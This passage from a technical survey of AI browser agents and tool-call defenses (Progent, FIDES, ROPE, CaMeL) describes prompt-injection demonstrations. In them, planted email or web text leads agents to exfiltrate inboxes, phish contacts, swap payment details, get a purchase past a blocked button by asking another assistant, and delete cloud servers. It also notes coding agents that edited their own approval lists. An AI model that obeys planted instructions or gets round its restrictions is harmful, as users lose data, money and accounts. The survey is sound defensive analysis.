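1Password concluded that its product had no vulnerability. The vault opened in a browser that its owner had authorized, so this conclusion is reasonable in the same sense as saying that GitHub's MCP server had no bug. The company still added settings that turn off automatic sign-in and require confirmation before the extension fills in a password. Perplexity improved its injection detection, made the agent ask for confirmation more often, and let users block the agent from specific sites.

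Blocking the agent on 1Password's site would have stopped the whole attack, but users had to set this up themselves. According to Zenity's press release, Perplexity had addressed the underlying problem before disclosure. That fits the file attack better than the vault attack, because Zenity Labs writes that users who keep the default settings remain exposed to the vault attack.

Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder, said of PleaseFix, "This is not a bug." He is right about the model's tendency to follow planted text, but less convincing about the damage, because Perplexity had chosen to let the agent open local files and was able to reverse that choice.

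### Claude in Chrome and ChatGPT Atlas

In August 2026, Zenity presented attacks on Comet, Atlas, Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome and Microsoft's Edge at the Black Hat conference, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. SecurityWeek's *Zero-Click AI Browser Hacking* describes two of them in more detail.

A user asked Claude to summarize recent emails, one of which contained hidden instructions. The agent then ran the attacker's code inside the user's Gmail session, and the code copied the inbox. The attack could also share the user's whole Google Drive and take over Slack and X accounts by passing on emailed verification codes. Zenity also says the attack worked even in Claude's "ask before acting" mode. Anthropic classified the reports as "informative", and SecurityWeek described the flaws as unpatched.

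In the Atlas demonstration, the user asked for help signing up for a newsletter mentioned in a post on X. A planted comment led the agent to send phishing messages to the user's WhatsApp contacts. In another version, Atlas filled an Amazon cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's. Restrictions prevented Atlas from clicking the final purchase button, so it asked Amazon's assistant, Rufus, to place the order.

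With one button blocked, the agent could still make a purchase by asking another program to do it. Like Cline's issue sorter, it could do more through another program than its own permissions allowed.

### A forged click in Claude's extension

The Hacker News (2026) reports that in May 2026 the security company Manifold found a separate flaw in Claude's extension that could be exploited without planted text. The extension accepted nine fixed tasks from Anthropic's own website, including three that read the user's Gmail, latest Google document and calendar. It did not check whether a person or a script had clicked to start a task, so another extension that could run scripts on that website could start one.

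In the default mode, the user still had to approve the task before Claude read anything, but if the user had chosen "Act without asking", the task ran immediately. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 in the default mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking". The Hacker News unpacked the version released on 7 July and confirmed that the flaw was still there. Anthropic had closed Manifold's report because it was already tracking the underlying problem under an earlier report.

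Manifold classifies this as indirect prompt injection, but "confused deputy" describes it better because the attacker only chooses among prompts that Anthropic wrote. The attacker also needs a malicious extension in the victim's browser, and Manifold demonstrated the forged click, not a theft of mail. The finding is narrower than Zenity's, but it shows how much can depend on a single approval setting.

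### How Chrome limits an agent to certain sites

Perplexity's site block allows every site by default and relies on the user to list exceptions. Google designed the agent in Chrome to reach only the sites a task requires, as Parker (2025) describes in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*.

Suppose a gardening club's secretary asks the agent to go to an online seed shop and buy the pumpkin seeds listed on the club's website. The planner, a version of Google's Gemini model, reads the pages and proposes what to do next. Google assumes that content on those pages may mislead the planner, so other parts of the system check its proposals.

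A gating function first selects the relevant origins and sorts them into a read-only set, from which the agent may take information, and a read-writable set, where it may also click and type. Here the club's website would be read-only and the shop read-writable. Chrome does not give the planner content from any other origin, including an advertisement in a frame on the shop's page. The planner can propose another site, but the gating function, which never receives web content, must approve it.

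Data from the permitted sites can go only to the writable ones. Chrome also checks any address the model composes and opens it only if it is a known public address. This check targets the method used in the Comet file attack, where the stolen data was part of the address.

Before each action, a second model called the User Alignment Critic checks whether the action serves the user's stated goal. The critic receives only metadata about the action, not the unfiltered page, so text planted in a product review cannot reach it directly. If the critic rejects an action, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan. After repeated rejections, the planner can return control to the user. Google based the critic partly on dual-LLM designs.

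Chrome also asks the user to confirm some steps:

- Before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. Chrome checks the address against a fixed list.
- Before it signs in to a site with Google Password Manager. The model has no direct access to the stored passwords.
- Before it buys something, makes a payment, sends a message or takes another consequential action. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" here, which is a weaker promise than a fixed list.

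A classifier also scans each page for prompt injections while the planner works, and blocks actions based on content it judges to be an attack.

Google's first version tracked only the read-writable set, so it limited where the agent could act but did not yet keep a separate list of read-only sites. Parker says Google wanted to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them.

### What the site limits would and would not stop

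The full design would probably have kept the agent on Reddit in Brave's demonstration, because summarizing a post doesn't require Gmail or the Perplexity account page. The limits should also have stopped the 1Password attack, since accepting a meeting requires a calendar but not a password vault. The email attack on Claude is harder to stop. The user had asked the agent to read Gmail, so the gate would have to allow access to Gmail, where the stranger's message and the private correspondence share an origin. Site limits could still keep the agent away from Drive, Slack and X.

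They would also do little if the harm stayed within one permitted site. A planted review in the seed shop could tell the agent to change the delivery address, as in the Amazon demonstration. The agent already has write access to the shop, so preventing this would depend on the critic or on the secretary noticing the address before paying.

Chrome can enforce a set of permitted sites in ordinary code, but a model has to judge whether a newly proposed site is relevant. Parker says the critic cannot be "poisoned directly from the web", but it could still be influenced indirectly, because a misled planner produces the action that the critic reviews. An attacker would have to get a harmful action past the critic, a model with little information and a simple task. That should be harder than misleading the planner alone, but Parker gives no success rates.

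Wang and colleagues propose a stricter rule in SOPGuard, a system that labels data with its origin and applies the same label to anything the agent writes from it. If the agent tries to put the data into a page from a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user. In their tests on BrowserOS, an open-source browser, SOPGuard reduced violations to zero and increased running time by 2 to 6 percent, with no significant loss in completed tasks.

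SOPGuard's result of zero excludes transfers that the user approved, and SOPGuard asks about every transfer it detects. The result shows that the labels worked in these tests, but it doesn't show that people would refuse an attacker's request. The secretary might have to confirm every seed name that the agent copied from the club's list into the shop's search box, and could easily stop reading the questions. Chrome's gate avoids this by treating both sites as part of one task, but this may let planted text make the agent move information from the club's site to the shop without asking the user.

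### Outside tests of Chrome's agent

Zenity's work on Gemini in Chrome is the main outside evidence. Google tried to stop the agent from opening services on the user's computer, but Zenity reports that it quickly got around the restriction and took control of the machine through a Jupyter notebook, a tool for running code. In another attack, false entries in the browser's history led the agent to delete live servers in the user's Amazon cloud account.

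These results show that an attacker could make Chrome's agent do serious damage. They don't establish how well the site limits work, because Zenity gives no success rates and doesn't say which of Google's checks failed. The second attack may have worked because the history changed the agent's information about its user and the cloud account was already a permitted site. Parker says that Chrome checks whether information from sources other than web pages is relevant, but relevant information can still be false.

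Unit 42, the research group at security company Palo Alto Networks, found that an ordinary extension could take over Chrome's Gemini panel and use its privileges to switch on the camera or read local files. This flaw was in the browser rather than the agent, so it isn't a test of the site limits either.

Google tests the agent with automatically generated malicious sites and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for serious breaches of its security boundaries. No independent study appears to have measured how often the site limits stop an attacker who knows about them.

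### Planted instructions on the public web

The Comet, Claude and Atlas attacks were demonstrations, and none of the researchers identified a real victim. But others have planted prompt injections on public websites. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) cites reports of them from Unit 42 and Google's security team, and *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) studies how common they are and what they were meant to achieve.

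A count of pages with planted instructions measures attempts, and not all of them threaten a user's accounts. A shop might hide a line asking AI assistants to recommend its products. Even a page with instructions to send money causes no loss unless an agent opens it, follows the instructions and can make the payment. A web search for planted text can find the page but can't show whether any of this happened. That evidence would have to come from the agent's logs, payment records or a user who noticed the missing money.

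## Checking every tool call: Progent, FIDES and ROPE

Limiting a browser agent to certain sites does little against a planted review that gets the agent to change the delivery address in a shop it is already using. Stopping that requires a check on each action and its arguments. Progent, FIDES and ROPE are research designs that add this check between an agent and its tools. The agent runs its usual loop and proposes a tool call, which code outside the model then allows or refuses. The check still applies if an attacker has manipulated the model.

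### The reference monitor

This kind of check is called a reference monitor, a term that goes back to a 1972 study by J. P. Anderson for the US Air Force. As Narisetty and colleagues summarize the study, a reference monitor must run on every access, be impossible to tamper with, and be small enough to verify.

The approval checks in several coding agents failed the first two requirements. Gemini CLI's check missed some commands, and Amp and Kiro let the agent edit its own approval list. The third requirement is the hardest for these newer designs because, although a short program that compares a tool call with a list of rules is easy to verify, a language model that writes the rules is not.

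Suppose the gardening club's treasurer tells an agent, "Pay the bill in this file." The file is a seed supplier's invoice, with an amount and an account number. An attacker could hide an instruction in it, such as to email the club's bank statements to a stranger. Or the attacker could replace the supplier's account number with their own.

### Progent: rules for tools and arguments

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent's permissions as a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids one tool and can set conditions on its arguments, such as requiring that a message go only to Alice. Rules that forbid a call take precedence, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. By default, it returns an error message explaining why it blocked the call, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task.

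Writing rules by hand for every request would be impractical, so a language model writes them. It drafts the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything from outside. The agent may later need permissions that this policy doesn't grant, for instance because an email from Alice asks for a summary on Slack. The model can then propose new rules, but by then it is reading text that an attacker may have written.

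Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one using an SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that the new policy P′ allows only calls that P already allows. If so, Progent applies the update automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval. Replacing one permitted recipient with another counts as an expansion, because the new policy allows a call that the old one blocked. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval.

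This works well against the hidden instruction in the invoice. There is no reason for the first policy to allow email, and if the planted text causes the model to add email later, the solver reports that the policy has expanded.

The swapped account number is harder. Shi and colleagues don't work through this case, but their rules imply two possible outcomes. The treasurer's request doesn't name an account, so the first policy may allow payments to anyone. After the agent reads the file, the model may restrict payments to the account number it contains. Progent applies that change without asking because it narrows the policy, even if the number belongs to a thief. If the first policy allows no payments, the model has to propose expanding it, and the treasurer can see the account number before any money moves.

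Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the rule writer. Progent reduced attack success from 39.9 to 1.0 percent without much loss of utility. On another benchmark, ASB, it reduced attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. The researchers approved every expansion automatically in these tests to simulate a careless user. When they switched updates off, the first policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5 percent. Most of the protection therefore came from rules that the model wrote before seeing any outside text.

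Progent's evaluation excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent from one legitimate hotel to another, because such attacks need no permissions beyond those the task requires. Progent also does not stop attacks in which planted text changes only what the agent tells its user.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also objects that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand, and that a hostile tool result may cause the update mechanism to relax the rules. The solver addresses the second problem only if someone reviews the expansions and is willing to refuse one.

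### LaunchSafe's replication

In 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe repeated the AgentDojo test with a much weaker model, Qwen2.5-7B. It served as both the agent and the rule writer, and ran on a single graphics processor. They paired the first eight user tasks from each of three environments with every attacker goal in that environment, and ran the whole study three times. They also wrote one adaptive attack, which presented the malicious action as a routine step the user had already authorized, to try to get the rule-writing model to permit it.

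| Environment | Attack success, no defense | With Progent | With Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defense | Utility under attack, with Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Mean | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The workspace results don't measure Progent's security, because no attack succeeded there even without a defense. Without those results, attack success still fell roughly sixfold, from about 39 to 6 percent.

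The adaptive figures come from very few cases. Eight Slack tasks and five attacker goals make 40 cases, so the drop from 10.8 to 4.2 percent means about two successes per run instead of about four. In banking, with 72 cases, successes rose from about one per run to about three.

Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack did worse on average because its milder wording, meant to reassure the rule writer, also made the agent less likely to obey. They acknowledge that, if so, the 2.6 percent partly reflects a weak attack. They also note that they tested only one small model and one attack design. They did not try attacks that use the model's internal values to optimize the planted text, or attacks that stay within the tools the policy already allows. Ma and colleagues provide stronger evidence. On GPT-4o-mini, their AutoDojo attack succeeded more often than static attacks had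 against four of five defenses, all except Progent.

Progent also had much larger drawbacks here than in the original tests. The agent completed about half as many Slack and workspace tasks under attack. Each task also took about 15 times as many model calls, because a model had to write the policy and reconsider it after tool calls. Some of the drop in completed tasks may be due to a small model writing poor rules.

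LaunchSafe sells security products built on checks of this kind, so it has a commercial interest in the approach. The loss of utility it reports runs against that interest, which makes that finding more credible.

### FIDES: labels that follow the data

Progent's rules can restrict who receives a payment, but they don't record where the account number came from. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that does. FIDES gives every piece of data a source label that records whether the data is trusted and who may read it.

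Anything derived from labelled data inherits the restrictions of every source's label. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is untrusted. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

The system then applies two rules before a tool call. A consequential action, such as a payment, must come from trusted data. Data may go only to people listed as readers on its label. The second rule limits what an attacker can gain, although an injection can still influence the agent. For example, the agent could send the club's bank statements only to people already allowed to see them.

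These rules are too strict for an ordinary agent. It's difficult to tell which parts of a text influenced a model's output, so after the model has read one untrusted email, everything it produces counts as untrusted. When Costa and colleagues enforced their policies on an ordinary agent using GPT-4o, with no attack under way, the share of tasks it completed fell from 98.8 to 37.5 percent in banking and from 93.3 to 20.0 percent in Slack.

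FIDES avoids some of this loss by hiding untrusted data from the model. It stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to another tool without reading the contents. If the agent needs something from the variable, it can query a second model that has no tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) therefore classifies FIDES, along with CaMeL, as a dual-LLM design, although the agent still chooses each step in an ordinary loop. The agent can also read the variable directly, but its later calls then count as untrusted.

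When the treasurer asks the agent to pay the bill, FIDES hides the invoice text. The second model extracts the account number and the amount into new variables, and the agent passes these to the payment tool. The decision to pay is trusted because it follows from the treasurer's request, but the account number is still untrusted. A policy that checks only the decision will allow the payment whether the number is the supplier's or a thief's, while one that also requires a trusted recipient will refuse it in either case. Costa and colleagues describe the stricter kind of policy for message recipients, but the policies they tested did not check arguments.

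The agent sees the hidden instruction to email the bank statements only if it opens the variable. If it does, the policy blocks both the email and the legitimate payment.

Costa and colleagues found no successful injections in AgentDojo with the policies on, compared with 152 against an ordinary agent without policies. They got both figures by inspecting the results themselves, whereas AgentDojo had counted three successes against FIDES. They attribute such differences to blocked calls that the benchmark scored as successes, actions that the policy permitted, and attacks that changed only text. The attack they used told the agent to carry out a series of tool calls, so it was a poor test of whether FIDES can stop an attacker from swapping the account number in a payment the user wanted.

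FIDES with GPT-4o completed 41 to 59 percent of tasks in the four environments, while an ordinary agent without policies completed 70 to 99 percent. Many of the failures were intended, since several banking tasks ask the agent to follow instructions in a file.

Hiding data can also lead the agent to act on incomplete information. In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The agent could see the amounts and dates, but FIDES had hidden the descriptions. It judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading what the payment was for. AgentDojo counted the task as completed, and the agent had violated no policy.

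Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, criticize two deliberate gaps in FIDES. The first is that FIDES does not track what an agent's decisions reveal about secrets. For example, if an agent emails a caterer only when a club's bank balance exceeds a certain amount, the caterer learns something about the balance even if the email doesn't mention it. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block almost every outgoing call after the agent had read anything secret.

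The second gap is an option that lets a policy accept very short untrusted answers, such as yes or no, because they can carry little information. A yes or no can't contain a thief's account number, but it could still determine whether the agent pays a bill. Garby and colleagues object that an auditor of a particular run can't tell a harmless answer from a leak. They also note that the FIDES tests left this option off.

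### ROPE: an accepted source for each sensitive value

In FIDES, the policy determines whether an untrusted account number may go into a payment. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) designed *ROPE* around that question. Four of the five also worked on AutoDojo. ROPE accepts a value for a sensitive argument if the value appears in the user's request, in content from an authenticated source that the request names, or in the user's own protected records, such as a log of past orders. It relies on existing identity checks, such as those mail systems use to verify a sender's address.

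Before ROPE can run, someone has to list every tool that changes something or sends data out, along with the arguments that could cause harm. Ma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 draft this list and then reviewed it themselves. The list includes web addresses that the agent opens, through which Comet leaked a file.

For each request, another model, called the router, selects which sources are acceptable for each argument. It reads the request and trusted facts about the user's account, but never the results of tool calls. Ordinary code then checks whether the proposed value appears whole in an accepted source, so a request that mentions greenseeds.com doesn't authorize seeds.com. Calls to read-only tools always pass, and the agent can change its plan as it works.

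ROPE's default rule would block payment of the treasurer's bill. The rule rejects an account number that appears only in the file, even though the treasurer named the file, because anyone could have written the text in it. Ma and colleagues observed almost the same result when a user asked an agent to download an electricity bill and pay it. ROPE blocked the payment even though there was no attack.

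The payment could go ahead if the treasurer typed the account number, or named the supplier and asked the agent to pay the bill in that supplier's email, provided the mail system had verified the sender's address. The router could also allow account numbers from the club's past payments, or mark the recipient as unrestricted, but an unrestricted recipient would let the agent pay anyone, including a thief. The hidden instruction to email the bank statements would fail under the default rule, because the stranger's address appears only in the invoice.

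Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentDyn, a benchmark whose tasks often require the agent to revise its plan. Across four models, static attacks succeeded against ROPE in 0.2 to 0.3 percent of cases. When there was no attack, the agents completed 22 to 45 percent of tasks with ROPE, compared with 37 to 65 percent without a defense.

With Progent, agents completed no more than 10 percent of the same tasks. GPT-4o completed 6.7 percent with Progent and 53.3 percent without a defense, so the loss LaunchSafe measured may not be due only to its small model. On AgentDojo, where requests usually specify more, agents with Progent kept most of their utility, and attacks on ROPE succeeded in about 4 percent of cases. The comparison did not include FIDES.

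Across the two benchmarks, 51 static attacks succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel, and involved no tool call. In another 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had asked it to message. In the remaining seven, the user had let a sensitive value be set entirely by text that an attacker could write.

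ROPE's proof covers where a value comes from, not whether the agent uses it properly. Planted text could still lead the agent to pay a genuine supplier twice. It could also change the amount, because ROPE guards only the recipient argument of the payment tool.

The result also depends on the router. Over AgentDyn's 60 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 loosened two of the default rules as the router. A cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, loosened 67, and attack success rose from 0.3 to 5.8 percent. Forbidding the router to loosen any rule cut attack success to zero with every model tested, but agents with the cheaper routers then completed only 15 to 18 percent of tasks, compared with 37 percent under the unrestricted Opus router. The code that compares values is small enough to verify, but the router is not, and much of ROPE's usefulness comes from the router.

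### When a person has to decide

If the invoice is the only source for an account number, none of the three designs can distinguish the supplier's number from a thief's. They can allow both, refuse both or refer the decision to the treasurer.

Progent requires the user's approval whenever an update would expand the agent's permissions. Shi and colleagues found that only 6 percent of updates on AgentDojo did this, and they conclude that approval takes users little effort. But a task can involve several updates. With five per task, users would get about one approval request in every three tasks. They would probably get more if they often asked the agent to do whatever a document says, because the initial policy would then cover less of the work.

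Attack success fell to zero when Shi and colleagues assumed that a person with strong security awareness reviewed the first policy and every expansion. This reviewer would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would reject any malicious address. When they instead approved everything automatically, attacks succeeded in 1.0 percent of cases. They did not study real users, who presumably fall between the two, but the small difference suggests that the benchmark's static attacks seldom depended on a bad approval.

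An attacker who knows about the approval step could try to get the treasurer to approve a fraudulent payment. The treasurer has asked the agent to pay a bill, so a request to approve a payment looks normal. To approve it safely, the treasurer has to compare the account number with a reliable source, such as an earlier invoice, and a busy treasurer may not do this.

Repeated questions may also make people less careful, which is known as approval fatigue. Narisetty et al. and Costa et al. both warn about it but, like Invariant, give no measurements, so they don't show how quickly it sets in or how many attacks it lets through.

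Confirmation therefore works best for rare decisions that the user can check. Progent's solver helps keep these decisions rare by handling routine updates itself. A confirmation prompt could help the user check a payment by showing the new account number next to the one the club paid last time.

ROPE refuses the payment instead of asking for approval, and the treasurer can then repeat the request with the account number included. Because this takes more effort than clicking "approve", it may prompt some people to check the number. But if the treasurer copies the number straight from the invoice, ROPE will treat it as trusted because it now appears in the user's request.

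### Who assigns the first label

All three designs assume that the user's own words are trustworthy, which fails when the user's message includes an account number copied from somewhere else. Narisetty and colleagues argue that every labelling system depends on whatever assigns the first label, and that published designs give too little detail about how to assign it. A monitor that follows its rules correctly will still allow an attack if a stranger's text is wrongly labelled as trusted, and the agent will refuse legitimate work if good data is wrongly labelled as untrusted.

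In FIDES, developers write a wrapper around each tool that labels the data the tool returns. For their tests, Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This allowed a clear test of the rest of the system, but only because the labels covered every place where an attack could appear in the tests. A company setting up FIDES for its own mail and files would have to decide which fields to mark as untrusted without a list of future attacks.

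Forgotten labels are a particular risk because, according to Narisetty and colleagues, the deployed form of FIDES treats unlabelled data as trusted. Garby and colleagues chose the same default for their own system. This saves developers from labelling everything, but one omission can let planted text through unnoticed. ROPE instead treats any content it can't attribute as untrusted. But it treats any tool missing from its list as read-only and lets it run unchecked, even if the tool sends data out. Progent is safer in this respect because it blocks any tool that has no rule.

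A label can also identify the sender correctly but be wrong about who wrote the content. Suppose the treasurer asks the agent to pay the bill that Ben emailed. The mail system can verify that the message came from Ben's address, but Ben may have forwarded an invoice from someone else. ROPE's guarantee assumes that the named source wrote the whole entry, so it could treat a stranger's account number in a forwarded message as if Ben had written it.

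The agent's own actions can cause a similar problem. It might save the account number from a false invoice in the club's list of payees, and ROPE might later accept that list as one of the treasurer's protected records. To prevent this, Ma and colleagues require any value the agent writes into a protected record to pass a check at least as strict as the check on any later payment that relies on that value.

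## Separating the planner from untrusted data: dual-LLM and CaMeL

Progent and ROPE check the tool calls of an agent that may already have read an attacker's text. In a dual-LLM design, the tool calls the agent can make are fixed before any such text arrives, and a separate model without tools reads that text. FIDES uses part of this design in its hidden variables. CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, adds a record of where each value came from.

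### Willison's two models

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed building an assistant from two models and an ordinary program called the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools, and Willison assumes it may start following an attacker's instructions at any moment. The controller runs both models and carries out the tool calls, but never shows the privileged model any free text written by the quarantined model.

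When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch the message and store it under a name, such as VAR1. It then sends a command to summarize VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as VAR2, and returns only a signal that the summary is complete. The privileged model then sends a command to display VAR2 to the user. Neither the email nor the summary enters the privileged model's context, so an instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary but can't start a tool call.

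The one exception is when the quarantined model only has to choose from a fixed list, such as a set of labels for bug reports. The controller can then check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model. An attacker could make the quarantined model choose the wrong label but could not get a new instruction to the privileged model.

Willison called the dual-LLM design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. His rules also forbid outgoing links and images wherever the quarantined model might combine untrusted content with private data. EchoLeak later used this kind of route to leak data.

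### A correct plan with a planted value

The dual-LLM pattern also has a gap that Willison had not noticed. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recounts an example from *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the DeepMind paper that introduced CaMeL. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document he requested, and says that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to read the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. But the quarantined model does the extracting, and text planted in the notes can make it return the attacker's address. The assistant then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

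A program's control flow is the sequence of steps it takes, and its data flow is the values that pass between those steps. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that separating the two models protects the control flow but not necessarily the data flow. With the treasurer's bill, for example, an attacker can swap the account number without changing the decision to pay.

### How CaMeL tracks each value

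In CaMeL, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted version of Python. The program contains every tool call the agent can make and the conditions for making it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. An email may determine which planned branch runs, but it can't add a branch.

A custom interpreter then runs the program one operation at a time and tags every value. The tag records the value's sources and who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). CaMeL's designers call this tag a capability, although it is not the unforgeable token that Hardy proposed for the compiler. The interpreter also tracks which values each new value came from, so an address extracted from an untrusted email is untrusted as well.

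Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function. The policy takes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call and gives a reason. The system can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy denies.

Willison points out that this separation can also protect privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's own computer. The company hosting the privileged model then receives the user's request but none of the emails or files.

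### Sending the meeting notes

Suppose the gardening club's secretary asks an agent to send the notes of Monday's meeting to Ben, whose address is in the notes. The privileged model might write this program:

```
notes = get_file("Monday meeting notes")
address = ask_quarantined("Find Ben's email address", notes, EmailAddress)
send_email(recipient=address, subject="Monday's notes", attachment=notes)
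```

The club shares the file with Ann, Ben and Carla. A visiting speaker also contributed a paragraph, so the file counts as untrusted. The club's policy for sending email requires that the recipient be permitted to read the attachment.

| Line | Clean notes | Notes with a planted address |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Get the file | The interpreter stores the file and tags it as untrusted, with Ann, Ben and Carla as readers. | The same. The tag depends on where the file came from, not on what it contains. |
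| 2. Extract the address | The quarantined model returns Ben's address. The interpreter checks that it has the form of an email address and tags it as derived from the notes. | The quarantined model returns a stranger's address. This also has the right form and receives the same tag. |
| 3. Send the email | The policy finds Ben among the readers, and the email goes out. | The policy does not find the stranger among the readers, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the secretary. |

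Under Willison's original pattern, the controller would have sent the notes to the stranger. If the planted text had also told the model to forward the club's bank statements, neither system would have done so, because the program contains no step that sends them.

The decision in the third line depends mostly on the list of readers. A policy that only required a trusted source for the address would block both emails, since both addresses come from the notes. If Ben had changed his address and the club had not updated its list, the reader policy would block the legitimate email too. It would also allow a planted address that belonged to Carla. She may read the notes, so nothing would leak, but Ben would not get them.

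### What the protection costs

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers reported that it completed 77 percent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack using OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. They also reported that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) attributes a figure of 67 percent to the designers' paper. The 77 and 67 percent figures may come from different versions of that paper or from different models.

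No attack succeeded within CaMeL's threat model, the set of attacks its designers meant it to stop. According to Garby and colleagues, two injections outside it counted as successes. In one, the user had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said to pay. In the other, the agent quoted a hotel review word for word, and AgentDojo's scoring code wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

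The size of the loss depends heavily on the policies, though seven percentage points would be modest. Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies off and then on. They also tested Randori, their own agent, which always enforces its policies. Randori lets the privileged model "endorse" a particular untrusted value by stating in the plan, before any outside text arrives, that the value may count as trusted.

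| System | Tasks completed without attack, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed without attack, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-5.2 | Successful attacks, MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 32 of 48 | 34 of 48 | 1 of 240 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 18 of 48 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | 36 of 48 | 31 of 48 | 2 of 432 | 0 of 432 |

Turning the policies on cut the number of banking tasks CaMeL completed by almost half. These tasks are few and often involve paying someone named in a file, so the loss is probably smaller for other kinds of work. But Garby and colleagues also cite a test on AgentDojo's Slack tasks in which CaMeL with policies completed only 7 of 21.

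Separating the models left few attacks for the policies to stop. In 97 of the 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack, the attacker needed a tool call or file read that would never appear in the plan, so the separation was normally enough. In the other 47, attacks seldom succeeded even with the policies off. Attacks aimed specifically at the values passed to tools would test the policies better.

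Both successful attacks on Randori came from the same pairing of user request and attack, which closely resembles the treasurer's bill. The user asked the agent to pay a bill in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The privileged model had endorsed the contents in advance. Without that endorsement, Randori would have blocked the attack, but it would also have blocked any legitimate payment based on a file.

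Somebody also has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this burden and the risk that users will tire of approving calls. Tallam and Miller suggest sorting actions by risk:

- The agent could read public or openly shared data after a basic check of its origin.
- It would need a quick confirmation to change something within the user's own environment if an argument were untrusted.
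- It would need multi-factor approval for irreversible or outward-facing actions, such as sending email.

They expect this to preserve over 90 percent of legitimate work, but that figure comes from evaluations of other access-control systems. Under their scheme, the secretary would have to approve the email to Ben even when nobody had tampered with the notes.

Tallam and Miller also propose reusing plans for common requests and replacing the quarantined model with conventional parsers where the data has a fixed format. They report that this can cut tokens and delay by up to half in internal tests, which they don't describe. Parsers are also attractive for security, because a program that only reads an amount from a fixed field doesn't follow instructions in the data.

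### A trusted request and an unchecked answer

CaMeL, like Progent, FIDES and ROPE, treats the user's whole request as trusted, a weakness Willison warned about in 2023. If the secretary pastes a visitor's email into the request and adds "deal with this", the visitor's words go directly to the privileged model, which writes the plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues show that the same thing can happen when the request comes from another agent.

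Tallam and Miller propose screening each request for suspicious links, unusual text and phrases meant to override earlier instructions. They report that screening takes less than five milliseconds but not how many attacks it catches. CaMeL otherwise doesn't use this kind of filter, and an attacker can reword a request to get past it. Tallam and Miller also propose tagging values from uploaded files, which fits CaMeL better. A policy could then keep those values out of irreversible actions unless someone granted an exception. Tagging would help with an attached invoice but not with text pasted into the request.

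CaMeL also doesn't protect the text the user reads. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its designers explicitly exclude attacks that only produce a misleading summary. A planted paragraph could make the quarantined model report that the committee had canceled the pumpkin competition, and no policy would block that report from being displayed.

Tallam and Miller propose a second model that checks each answer for suspicious links, planted instructions and contradictions with the task. They cite language models' scores of over 90 percent on MNLI, a benchmark for deciding whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another, but MNLI doesn't measure how well a model detects a lie written by an attacker. Willison is generally skeptical of such filters but considers a warning about copy-and-paste tricks a possible exception, because overcaution is acceptable in a warning. Such a warning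 still wouldn't help with the canceled competition, because that attack only needs the user to believe the summary.

### When the document decides the next step

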